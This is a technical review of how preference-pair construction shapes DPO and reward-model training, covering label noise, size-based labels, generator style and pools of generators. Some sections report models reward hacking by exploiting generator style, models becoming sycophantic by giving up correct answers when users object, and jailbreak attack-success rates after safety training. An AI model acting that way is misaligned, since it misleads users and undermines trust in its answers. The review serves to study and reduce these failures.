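In Sun and colleagues' experiment, changing only the random seed moved the average on four reasoning benchmarks by as much as changing the labels did in the other experiments. The comparison is rough, because Sun and colleagues merged several trained sets of weights, and because Lambert and Geng averaged over 11 or 12 benchmarks, which should reduce the variation. Still, none of these label changes had an effect clearly larger than chance.

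The labels may still have had an effect, because the same variation could hide a loss of half a point or more. More runs would help reveal it, as would comparing models that share a seed. In Sun and colleagues' tests, scores on the search benchmark MuSiQue varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points between seeds, but the difference between the two merging methods, which used the same trained weights, had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

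### How often size-based labels match the right answer

In a June 2026 study, Sun and colleagues also checked size-based labels against known answers. They could do this only for the roughly one-fifth of pairs in which exactly one response was correct. The last column shows how much each dataset raised Qwen3-8B's average score.

| Chosen over rejected | Task | Pairs with one correct answer | Labels right on those pairs | Gain |
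|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B over 1.5B | reasoning | 23.6% | 66.3% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | reasoning | 20.3% | 66.8% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | reasoning | 18.8% | 66.7% | 0.8 |
| Search-R1 7B over 3B | search | 21.3% | 88.2% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 4B over 1.7B | search | 19.2% | 89.0% | 2.2 |
| AceSearcher 7B over 3B | search | 20.8% | 84.5% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | search | 17.6% | 89.1% | 0.2 |

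Label accuracy doesn't explain why some datasets raised scores more than others. The three reasoning datasets have almost the same accuracy, but their gains range from 0.8 to 4.7 points. On search, the Llama pair has the most accurate labels and the smallest gain. The DeepSeek dataset raised the score more than any other, even though a third of its checkable labels were wrong.

The reasoning gains match the strength of the model that wrote the chosen responses better than they match the gap between the paired models. The larger DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models average 67.2, 62.7 and 58.7 on the reasoning benchmarks, the same order as the gains. The gaps to their smaller partners are 11.9, 9.3 and 11.4 points, which don't follow that order. This favours Pan and colleagues' view over Geng's, but there are only three pairs, and the model families also differ in how they write.

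The labels were more accurate where the larger model had a bigger advantage. On search, the chosen responses were correct 14 to 16 percentage points more often than the rejected ones, compared with 6 to 8 points on reasoning. Part of the search advantage arose because Sun and colleagues removed chosen responses with formatting errors but kept rejected responses that had them.

The check cannot rank the responses in the remaining pairs. Sun and colleagues say that both responses were usually wrong. That is surprising for the reasoning data, which use school mathematics problems from GSM8K, because the larger models solve 74 to 84% of that benchmark's test questions. The exact-match check may have marked some right answers as wrong because they were in an unexpected format, in which case the 66% figures may be too low.

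Geng and colleagues' proof also allows for many wrong labels. In high dimensions, two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy disagree on about 44% of inputs, and the label is wrong in the 39% of those cases where the worse teacher is right. Most such pairs of teachers still improve the student, because the better teacher is right more often.

Size-based labelling failed with ZeroSearch, a model trained to search with a simulated search engine. Training on responses from its 7B and 3B versions lowered Qwen3-8B's MuSiQue score by 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two versions trained on simulated searches of different difficulty and so learned different skills, in which case the larger model's response would not simply be a better version of the smaller one's. But the drop is well within the variation between seeds on this benchmark, and the check of label accuracy didn't include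 this pair. Sun and colleagues report a similar failure with SSRL, which also trains a model to search without a real search engine.

### Errors on close pairs and on clear pairs

Judges probably disagree most when two responses are about equally good. In those cases, picking the worse response does little harm. Random flips also reverse the labels on pairs in which one response is far better. This could explain why swapping judges has so little effect while random flips do clear damage.

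Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if one response has a reward 0.2 higher than the other, the label is right with probability $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. With a gap of 2, it is right 88% of the time. A wrong label lowers the quality of the chosen response by the size of the gap, so the average loss is the gap times the chance of an error.

| Reward gap | Labels right under Bradley–Terry | Average loss from those errors | Average loss from 20% random flips |
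|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.80 |

In a dataset with equal numbers of these four kinds of pair, Bradley–Terry errors would affect 21% of the labels and lower the average quality of the chosen responses by 0.17. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels would lower it by 0.36, more than twice as much.

However, Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as random flips at the same noise rate. This is partly because of how they produced the errors. They divided the reward gap by a constant before applying the formula, and raised the constant to get more errors. For 20% noise on the summarisation data, the constant was 0.9, and a pair with a gap of 2 would get the wrong label 10% of the time. For 40% noise, the constant was 3.9, and the same pair would get the wrong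 label 37% of the time. So at high noise rates, the errors were no longer concentrated on close pairs.

At 20% noise they still were, so a difference should have appeared if close pairs mattered much less. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference, with 5 to 10 runs for each result, so the close-pairs explanation is plausible but probably incomplete.

The tests also differ. Studies of random flips mostly use a judge to compare the trained model's responses with another model's, while the judge-swap and relabelling experiments average over many benchmarks with checkable answers. Preference labels seem to affect judged chat scores more than benchmark averages. Among models trained on labels from Lambert and colleagues' five judges, AlpacaEval scores differed by 2.9 points and averages by 0.7. In Geng and colleagues' Llama experiment, training on reversed labels instead of correct ones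 lowered the AlpacaEval score by 2.8 points and the average by 1.1.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) similarly found that randomly corrupting 25% of the labels did little overall damage to the reward models trained on them. Accuracy on safety questions stayed high until all the labels were random, while accuracy on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more. The safety pairs may have had clearer differences, which a model can learn even from noisy labels.

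### Random errors as lost training

Early in training, randomly flipping labels at rate $\varepsilon$ reduces the training signal to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its original strength. If this reduction were the only effect, training longer should make up for it.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* has data that can test this idea, from training Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on UltraFeedback for one or two epochs (passes through the data) with different shares of the labels flipped. The table shows win rates against a model trained for two epochs on the original labels. The third column is the number of epochs times $1 - 2\varepsilon$, an estimate of how much useful training remains.

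| Epochs | Labels flipped | Effective epochs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 26.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 34.5 |
| 1 | none | 1.0 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 45.9 |
| 2 | none | 2.0 | 50.0 |

In this experiment, randomly flipping labels had much the same effect as shortening the training run. Two epochs with 30% of the labels flipped and one epoch with 10% flipped both amount to 0.8 effective epochs, and their win rates differed by less than a percentage point. Two epochs with 10% flipped did much better than one epoch with none flipped.

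Training can't absorb label errors indefinitely. A second epoch repeats the same wrong labels, and a model that sees them often enough may memorise them. The experiment also used a small model. With more epochs or a higher learning rate, the damage could be greater than the formula predicts.

New pairs are a safer remedy than repeated ones, but the number needed grows quickly. With $n$ pairs, the useful push grows in proportion to $n(1-2\varepsilon)$, while the random variation grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. To match the ratio of signal to noise from $n_0$ correctly labelled pairs, a developer needs about

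$$n = \frac{n_0}{(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2}$$

That is 1.6 times as many pairs at a noise rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Whether to pay for better labels or for more pairs therefore depends heavily on how noisy the labels are.

A correction to the loss can restore the size of the push but not the lost information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variant called robust DPO, which assumes a known rate of random flips:

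$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\, L_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\, L_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The second term is the loss the pair would have with its label swapped. At the start of training, the formula multiplies every update by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.67 at a noise rate of 20%. On average, this cancels the shrinkage caused by flipped labels, but it also enlarges the updates from wrong labels. According to the guide, most real noise rates are between 5 and 20%, lower than the 20 to 40% in most of the estimates that Gao and colleagues collected.

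### Random and systematic errors in the two-outcome example

The earlier example with only good and bad answers shows how a wider gap can compensate for random errors. When 60% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones were good, training with $\beta = 1$ raised the model's share of good answers from 90% to 97%.

Only pairs with one good and one bad response teach the model which kind is better. The good response is chosen and the bad one rejected in 42% of all pairs (0.6 × 0.7), and the reverse is true in 12% (0.4 × 0.3), a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Flipping 20% of the labels changes these shares to 36% and 18%, a ratio of 2 to 1. Training then raises the model's odds of a good answer from 9 to 18, which means 94.7% of its answers are good. Without the flips, the odds would rise to 31.5.

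If only 10% of the rejected responses are good, the shares before any flips are 54% and 4%. Flipping 20% of the labels changes them to 44% and 14%, a ratio of 3.1 to 1, and the trained model gives good answers 96.6% of the time. Worse rejected responses therefore almost make up for the flipped labels, which is consistent with Geng and colleagues' view.

Systematic errors would affect the model differently from random ones. If every label were reversed on one recognisable fifth of the prompts, such as those where the good answer is a refusal, the model would still give good answers 97% of the time on the other prompts. On the affected prompts, its odds of giving a good answer would fall from 9 to 2.6, which means good answers only 72% of the time.

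| Labels | Good answers, $\beta = 1$ | Good answers, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 20% flipped at random | 94.7% | 99.99% |
| All flipped on a fifth of the prompts | 92% | 80% |

Both kinds of error affect the same number of labels. With a smaller $\beta$, which amplifies the preferences in the pairs, the random flips have almost no effect. The systematic errors do more harm, because the model learns to give bad answers to nearly all of the affected prompts. More data wouldn't correct the systematic errors, since the new pairs would contain the same mistake. The example assumes that the model learns perfectly from unlimited data, so real effects would be less extreme.

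Cho and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a real model. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered its accuracy at ranking pairs by only one point, but flipping 10% based on response length lowered its accuracy close to chance.

Mistakes by AI judges are unlikely to be purely random. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of DPO for image generators, compared a vision-language model's labels with people's preferences and found patterns in the prompts on which they disagreed. Tülu's lower resistance to jailbreaks after training on the Qwen pairs suggests that size-based labels can have systematic errors too.

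Swapping one judge for another can't reveal an error that both judges make. If all five judges that Lambert and colleagues used overrated the same kind of response, their labels would have agreed and the trained models would have scored about the same. Finding such an error requires a different kind of check, such as human labels on a sample of pairs or a test whose answers don't depend on a judge.

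## Unintended differences between the responses, and how many models should write them

A label marks the better response but not what makes it better, so DPO can also teach a model differences that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal saw this when they always chose Gemma's response over Mistral's. Gemma used more emojis, and so did the models after training. Two Llama models trained on these pairs fell below their starting level on six of eight chat scores. When a reward model labeled the same responses instead, all eight scores improved. Style explains only part of the drop, since always choosing Gemma also made many of the labels wrong.

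### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this problem is worst when one fixed pair of generators writes all the responses, as in size-based labelling. One could guess the label from a single feature, such as whether a response has section headings. If only one response has them, the guess is that it was the chosen one. Otherwise, the guess is made at random.

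Suppose the generator of the chosen responses uses headings at rate $p$, the other generator uses them at a lower rate $q$, and the two write independently. The guess is then right with probability

$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q)$$

If $q$ is the higher rate, the absence of headings indicates the chosen response, so in general the accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p-q|$. With headings in 70% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses, it is 75%. More data from the same two generators doesn't change this, because the gap comes from how often each generator uses headings.

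A feature that looks uninformative across a whole dataset can still predict the label within each subject. Suppose one generator uses headings in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, and the other does the opposite. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics and chat answers, each generator uses headings half the time overall. But within each subject, headings predict the label 80% of the time, and a model can easily tell mathematics from chat. A model can also combine clues. Ten independent features that each predict the label 60% of the time would together predict it about 73% of the time.

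Drawing the generators from a pool weakens such clues because $p - q$ then varies from pair to pair, and the accuracy depends on its average. If the generator that uses more headings writes the chosen response in half of the pairs and the rejected response in the other half, the differences cancel and the accuracy falls to 50%.

These differences don't cancel out for a feature that better models generally share. If strong models write longer answers than weak ones, length will predict the label however many models are used. The argument also assumes that the judge ignores the feature, but real judges often favour length and formatting. *Olmo 3* reports a bias toward longer responses both in its judged pairs, which came from a large pool, and in its size-based pairs. The generators also have to vary within each subject. If one pair of models answers all the mathematics questions and another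 answers all the chat questions, each subject still has a fixed pair.

### Single pairs against a pool

To test the argument, Curci and colleagues started with the preference data for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge supplied the labels. They kept the prompts and built five new datasets, each from a single pair of models, with the larger model's response always chosen. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best pair, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, raised it by 0.67.

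The original data differ from the single pairs in having both more generators and a judge. Curci and colleagues therefore built another dataset with nine generators and no judge. They sorted the nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and, for each prompt, took the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table shows the average gains of four other models on seven benchmarks.

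| Model | Original data, with judge | Single pairs, average of five | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 3.18 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 3.83 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 2.64 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Across the four models, using nine generators closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the single pairs and the original data. All of that improvement came from IFEval. On the other six benchmarks, the average gain was 0.1 points with nine generators and 0.2 with single pairs. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks that determined the tiers, so the chosen responses came from models much better at following instructions. A wider gap in that skill could explain the gain just as well as greater variety.

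A model that could recognise which generator wrote each response would also get every label in the nine-generator data right, because a higher tier always beats a lower one. Using many generators makes them harder to recognise from simple style features, but the same generator can beat another on one prompt and lose to it on the next only if a judge assigns the labels.

Length is the easiest clue to check. The chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs, in 81 to 87% of the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, and in 44 to 48% of the OLMo 2 pairs. On the four models in the table, the OLMo 2 pair of 32B over 1B worked best, with an average gain of 0.95, while the two Qwen3 pairs added almost nothing, which fits the argument. But on OLMo2-1B-SFT, the OLMo 2 pairs lowered the score, and the Qwen3 pairs did slightly better. One possible reason is that the rejected responses in the OLMo 2 pairs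 came from OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a later version of the same model, so training may have suppressed the model's own way of writing.

To look for clues other than length, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K, such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols that mark a final answer. For an OLMo 2 pair, the classifier rated a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, picked as an extreme case, it did so 100% of the time. So the labels are easy to predict from formatting alone, at least in school mathematics. They didn't run the classifier on the original data, so the test doesn't show how much a pool reduces the problem.

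During training, models also learned to rank the single pairs correctly about 27% more often than the original pairs, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, with the models exploiting generator style. Their interpretation assumes that the quality gap is about the same in both kinds of data. Pairs with a wider quality gap or cleaner labels would also be easier to rank, so the result is consistent with reward hacking but doesn't establish it.

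### Why single pairs worked in other studies

These results are hard to reconcile with the success of single pairs on larger models. The next table compares the average gains of three SFT models on IFEval, TruthfulQA, MATH and GSM8K, using Geng and colleagues' results for the larger two. The benchmark versions differ, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Starting model | Single pair | Multi-model data with a judge |
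|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | −0.1 (average of five) | 4.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 9.3 | 9.5 |

Geng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, which was not one of Curci and colleagues' five pairs. But the choice of pair probably isn't the main explanation, because *Olmo 3* had success with Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, which was one of the five.

The size of the trained model may matter, if small models are more likely to learn surface features. But Curci and colleagues also trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs in which Qwen3 4B's response was chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's. Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B got worse, Aya-23-8B gained 0.8 points, and all three did better with the original data, so size can't be the whole explanation. However, the original data added only 0.5 to 1.8 points to these models, so they may have had little to learn from the prompts.

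Training settings differed too. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often did serious damage with single pairs, so they tried much lower rates. Some of their near-zero results may come from rates too low to change the model much. *Olmo 3* used $10^{-6}$ on its 7-billion-parameter model and still got a large gain. One could test whether the models or the data account for the disagreement by training OLMo2-1B-SFT on Geng and colleagues' Qwen 2.5 pairs, and Tülu on all five of Curci and colleagues' pairs.

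### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

A model can also learn an unwanted behaviour that never appears in the responses. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied models that give up a correct answer when the user objects. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly and followed each answer with 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

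For the 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model, the rate was 12.5% after SFT and 31.6% after DPO, and stayed at about that level through the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO data consisted of 125,000 size-based pairs (Qwen3 32B over 0.6B), 125,000 judged pairs and 10,000 longer conversations. When Blank and colleagues trained on only one type of pair, the rate was 38.1% with the size-based pairs and 21.1% with the judged pairs.

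They found nothing in the data that taught this directly. Only 11 conversations had a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. A judge found that about 6% of both the chosen and the rejected responses agreed with a user's opinion. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

The sycophancy of the two generators did predict the result. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of generators, and the logarithm of the ratio between the generators' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. A ratio makes sense because the ideal DPO model depends on how much more likely a response is to be chosen than rejected. The table shows seven of the pairs.

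| Chosen over rejected | Chosen generator's rate | Rejected generator's rate | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |

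With the first pair, the trained model became almost three times as sycophantic as the more sycophantic of its two generators, much as Geng and colleagues' model wrote far more headings than any of its training examples. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the smaller model is more sycophantic and choosing it raised the rate, which suggests that the increase isn't only an effect of preferring larger models. But the ratio doesn't explain every result, because choosing Qwen3 14B over 4B doubled the rate from its level after SFT even though the 14B model is slightly less sycophantic.

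The contrast between chosen and rejected responses seems important for this effect. SFT on the chosen responses of the whole dataset raised the rate only to 21.3%, while six other methods that train on both raised it to between 32% and 45%.

The most direct comparison of a single pair of models with a pool comes from Tülu 3. Its official DPO data, built with a pool of generators and a judge, lowered Tülu-3-8B-SFT's sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took the chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. A pool makes it less likely that every chosen response comes from one very sycophantic model. It can still raise the rate, as *Olmo 3*'s judged pairs did, perhaps because the better models in a pool tend to be more sycophantic.

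Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 individual pairs with a method that had worked well against another unwanted behaviour, but it had little effect on sycophancy. Sycophancy grew with the amount of data, from 14.3% with 10,000 random size-based pairs to 33.0% with 100,000, so each pair seems to contribute a little. Correcting labels wouldn't help either if the larger model's response really is the better one.

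The finding covers one kind of sycophancy in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and it depends on how the user objects. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the *Olmo 3* model gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so there was little room for an increase. Reversing the labels almost eliminated sycophancy in the main test, but it also cut the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its answers no longer contained a readable choice.

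### Pools in safety training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *More is Less* that pools can be harmful when the aim is to make a model refuse dangerous requests. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, with several sources of responses, and tested each model on 100 jailbreaking prompts. An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o gave the response the worst harmfulness score. The table averages their results over the six models.

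| Source of the pairs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Model being trained, best over worst | 14% |
| Pool of 11 models, best over worst | 22% |
| Original dataset with human labels | 26% |
| Pool of six models, best over worst | 28% |
| GPT-4o over the model being trained | 54% |
| Larger open model over the model being trained | 55% |
| Original chosen response over the model being trained | 57% |

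In the first, second and fourth rows, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. Each of the six models had its lowest attack rate with its own responses. However, on a cruder test that checks for stock refusal phrases, the pool of 11 matched the model's own responses for one model and beat them for the other five. The case against pools is therefore weaker than it appears from the table.

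Fixed roles did far more harm than pooling. With GPT-4o's responses always chosen, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues think that the models learned superficial patterns instead of caution. They looked for the pattern in pairs that combined the original chosen responses with Llama-2-7B's own, but length, formatting and relevance to the prompt did not explain the failure. The attack rate was 51% before any changes, 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts, and 53% when both responses had to be equally relevant.

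Label errors may have contributed, because nobody checked that the chosen response in the fixed pairs was the safer one. The model's own responses were always the rejected ones, so training may have suppressed its refusals along with its mistakes. The source of the responses made almost no difference on general benchmarks.

These results don't contradict Curci and colleagues' argument. If one model writes both responses, $p$ and $q$ are equal, and the generator's style can't predict the label unless the judge favours that style. The main risk is giving two generators fixed roles, which developers can avoid by using either a varied pool of generators or a single generator for both responses. With a single generator, they need a judge or reward model, because they can't use model size to rank two responses from the same model. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether one generator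 is better than many in general, because their single generator was always the model being trained, which may have other advantages.

### Pairs that differ in fewer ways

Developers can also choose pairs that differ mainly in quality. Huang and Goyal's measure for this, the distance-calibrated reward margin or DCRM, divides the quality gap by how different the responses are:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5}{e + d + 1}$$

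Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $d$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. For the small score differences in their data, the numerator is about a quarter of the score difference, so halving the distance raises DCRM about as much as doubling the score difference.

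Across their datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the quality gap alone. They then used DCRM to select pairs, taking the pair with the highest DCRM from five Mistral responses to each prompt instead of the best and worst responses. This narrowed the average quality gap but raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 19.4 to 21.7 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 15.5 to 17.4 for Llama-2-7B.

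The gains were smaller when the models' own responses were already similar. For Llama-2-7B's own responses, the score was 22.4 whether pairs were selected by DCRM or by the quality gap. Removing the quality gap from the DCRM formula, so that the most similar responses were paired, lowered the score to 14.8, so similarity helps only if the remaining difference is useful.

Lee and colleagues selected pairs by a more specific difference. A judge rated mathematics solutions on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs that differed most in one of these qualities could match or beat training on all 16,500, and coherence between steps was the most consistently useful quality to select by.

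Another option is to write pairs whose two responses differ as little as possible. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called CLAIR. The model being trained writes a response, and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, makes small improvements to it. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. To separate the effect of small changes from that of a stronger author, the researchers also built pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch.

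They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the change from a starting score of 41.45, using the best of 18 checkpoints. APO-zero, their own loss, raises the probability of the chosen response and separately lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO depends only on the difference between the two.

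| Chosen response | SFT | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's response | +0.65 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own response | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |
| Better of two Llama responses | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 |

Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's responses improved the model, but DPO on the same responses, paired with Llama's own, made it clearly worse (second row). DPO did 5.6 points better with the revisions, which came from the same stronger model. This is good evidence that unneeded differences between the responses can do harm, though the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since a revision and a fresh answer may also differ in quality.

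With DPO, minimal revisions still did much worse than Llama's own pairs on this version of the test, though the two were about equal on a later version. One possible reason is likelihood displacement, since DPO is more likely to lower the probability of the chosen response when the two responses are similar. APO-zero directly raises that probability. A developer who makes the responses more alike may therefore also need a different loss.

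## Whether the answer changes when the pairs train a reward model

Nearly all the results so far come from DPO, which trains the language model directly on the responses in the pairs. When the pairs train a reward model instead, the language model, usually called the policy at this stage, learns only from the reward model's scores for its own responses.

Training a reward model on the pairs should make the quality of the chosen responses less important. A high score for a chosen response doesn't teach the policy to write that response, so two mediocre responses can be as useful as two excellent ones if the difference between them shows what people want. It should also help if the pairs resemble what the policy will write, because the reward model has to rank the policy's responses.

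Label accuracy should matter more, at least when the errors follow a pattern. If the labels favour long answers, the reward model will too, and a policy trained to maximise its scores may end up writing longer answers than any in the data. Random errors should do less harm. As with DPO, if they flip fewer than half of the labels, the better response is still preferred more often, so with enough data the reward model would rank the two responses correctly, though with a smaller difference in score.

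### Nine ways to pick a pair

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested DPO and reward models on pairs from the same pool of responses. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered every UltraFeedback prompt. The team built datasets using nine rules for picking two of the 30 responses. For all but one rule, Qwen3 235B judged which of the two was better.

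Four of the rules are simple:

- **Random** picks any two responses.
- **UltraFeedback** picks the best of four random responses and another of the four.
- **MaxMin** picks the best and worst of all 30.
- **DeltaQwen** always prefers Qwen3 32B's response to Qwen3 0.6B's, without a judge.

The other five rules first predict how good each response is. Twenty small networks, built on top of an existing reward model, score every response. The average score is the prediction, and the spread of the scores sets its upper and lower bounds. The networks learn from the judge's new labels after every 64 prompts.

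InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. DTS and MaxMinLCB aim to pick two strong responses, while the team's own two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, aim to pick two responses with a large gap in quality. DRTS draws a random score for each response between that response's lower and upper bounds and picks the response with the highest score, then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from one response's upper bound to the other's lower bound.

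Two models were trained from Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset, one with DPO and one as a reward model. The DPO column below shows the average gain on four benchmarks. The last column shows the reward model's gain on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which mostly tests whether a reward model can find the one correct response among four.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Chosen score | Rejected score | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
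|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

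DeltaQwen was the best rule for DPO and by far the worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward-model result to the pairs' lack of variety. A reward model can fit these pairs by recognising the larger Qwen model's style, which doesn't help it rank responses by other models. A DPO model doesn't have to rank other models' responses, and it may improve just by moving toward the larger Qwen model's way of answering.

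The results also suggest that reward models depend less on chosen quality than DPO does. InfoMax had by far the worst chosen responses, yet its reward model gained about 7 points more than those trained on DTS and MaxMinLCB pairs, whose chosen responses were among the best. All three rules did badly with DPO. Across the eight rules that use the judge, chosen quality correlates at 0.36 with the DPO gain and −0.17 with the reward model gain. The quality gap correlates at 0.97 and 0.82, respectively. Eight datasets are too few for precise figures, and the team tuned some rules separately for the two tests, so DPO and the reward model didn't always train on the same pairs.

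The benefit of large gaps is less certain for reward models than for DPO. When the team repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the reward models gained 27.7 and 28.2 points on average, about the same as the single result for random pairs. The DPO models gained 11.4 and 10.1 points, still far more than with random pairs.

For about 60,000 prompts, MaxMin needs 1.8 million judge scores, while DRTS and DeltaUCB need roughly 120,000. Models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat models trained with DPO on 60,000 random pairs, but reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full original UltraFeedback data.

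Skywork's preference data, which its developers curated for reward models, shows the same split between reward modeling and DPO. It raised the RewardBench 2 score by 37.7 points but the DPO average by only 4.4. DeltaQwen pairs for the same prompts raised the RewardBench 2 score by 12.9 points and the DPO average by 14.9.

### PPO and DPO on the same data

RewardBench 2 tests the reward model, not the policy that learns from it. For each of five datasets, Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO, and also trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to train a policy with PPO. The table shows the average scores over their benchmark categories.

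| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |

PPO did better than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. The datasets ranked in the same order with both methods, and the best was 6.3 points ahead of the worst in each case. But the datasets differ in prompts, responses and labels, so we can't tell from this comparison whether any one of these matters more or less with PPO.

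On the Chatbot Arena data, safety fell less with a reward model than without one, contrary to the expectation that a reward model makes bad labels more harmful. DPO on these votes lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, while PPO lowered it only to 79.4. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers preferred toxic answers. If so, DPO trained the model directly on those answers, while PPO trained it only on answers it wrote itself.

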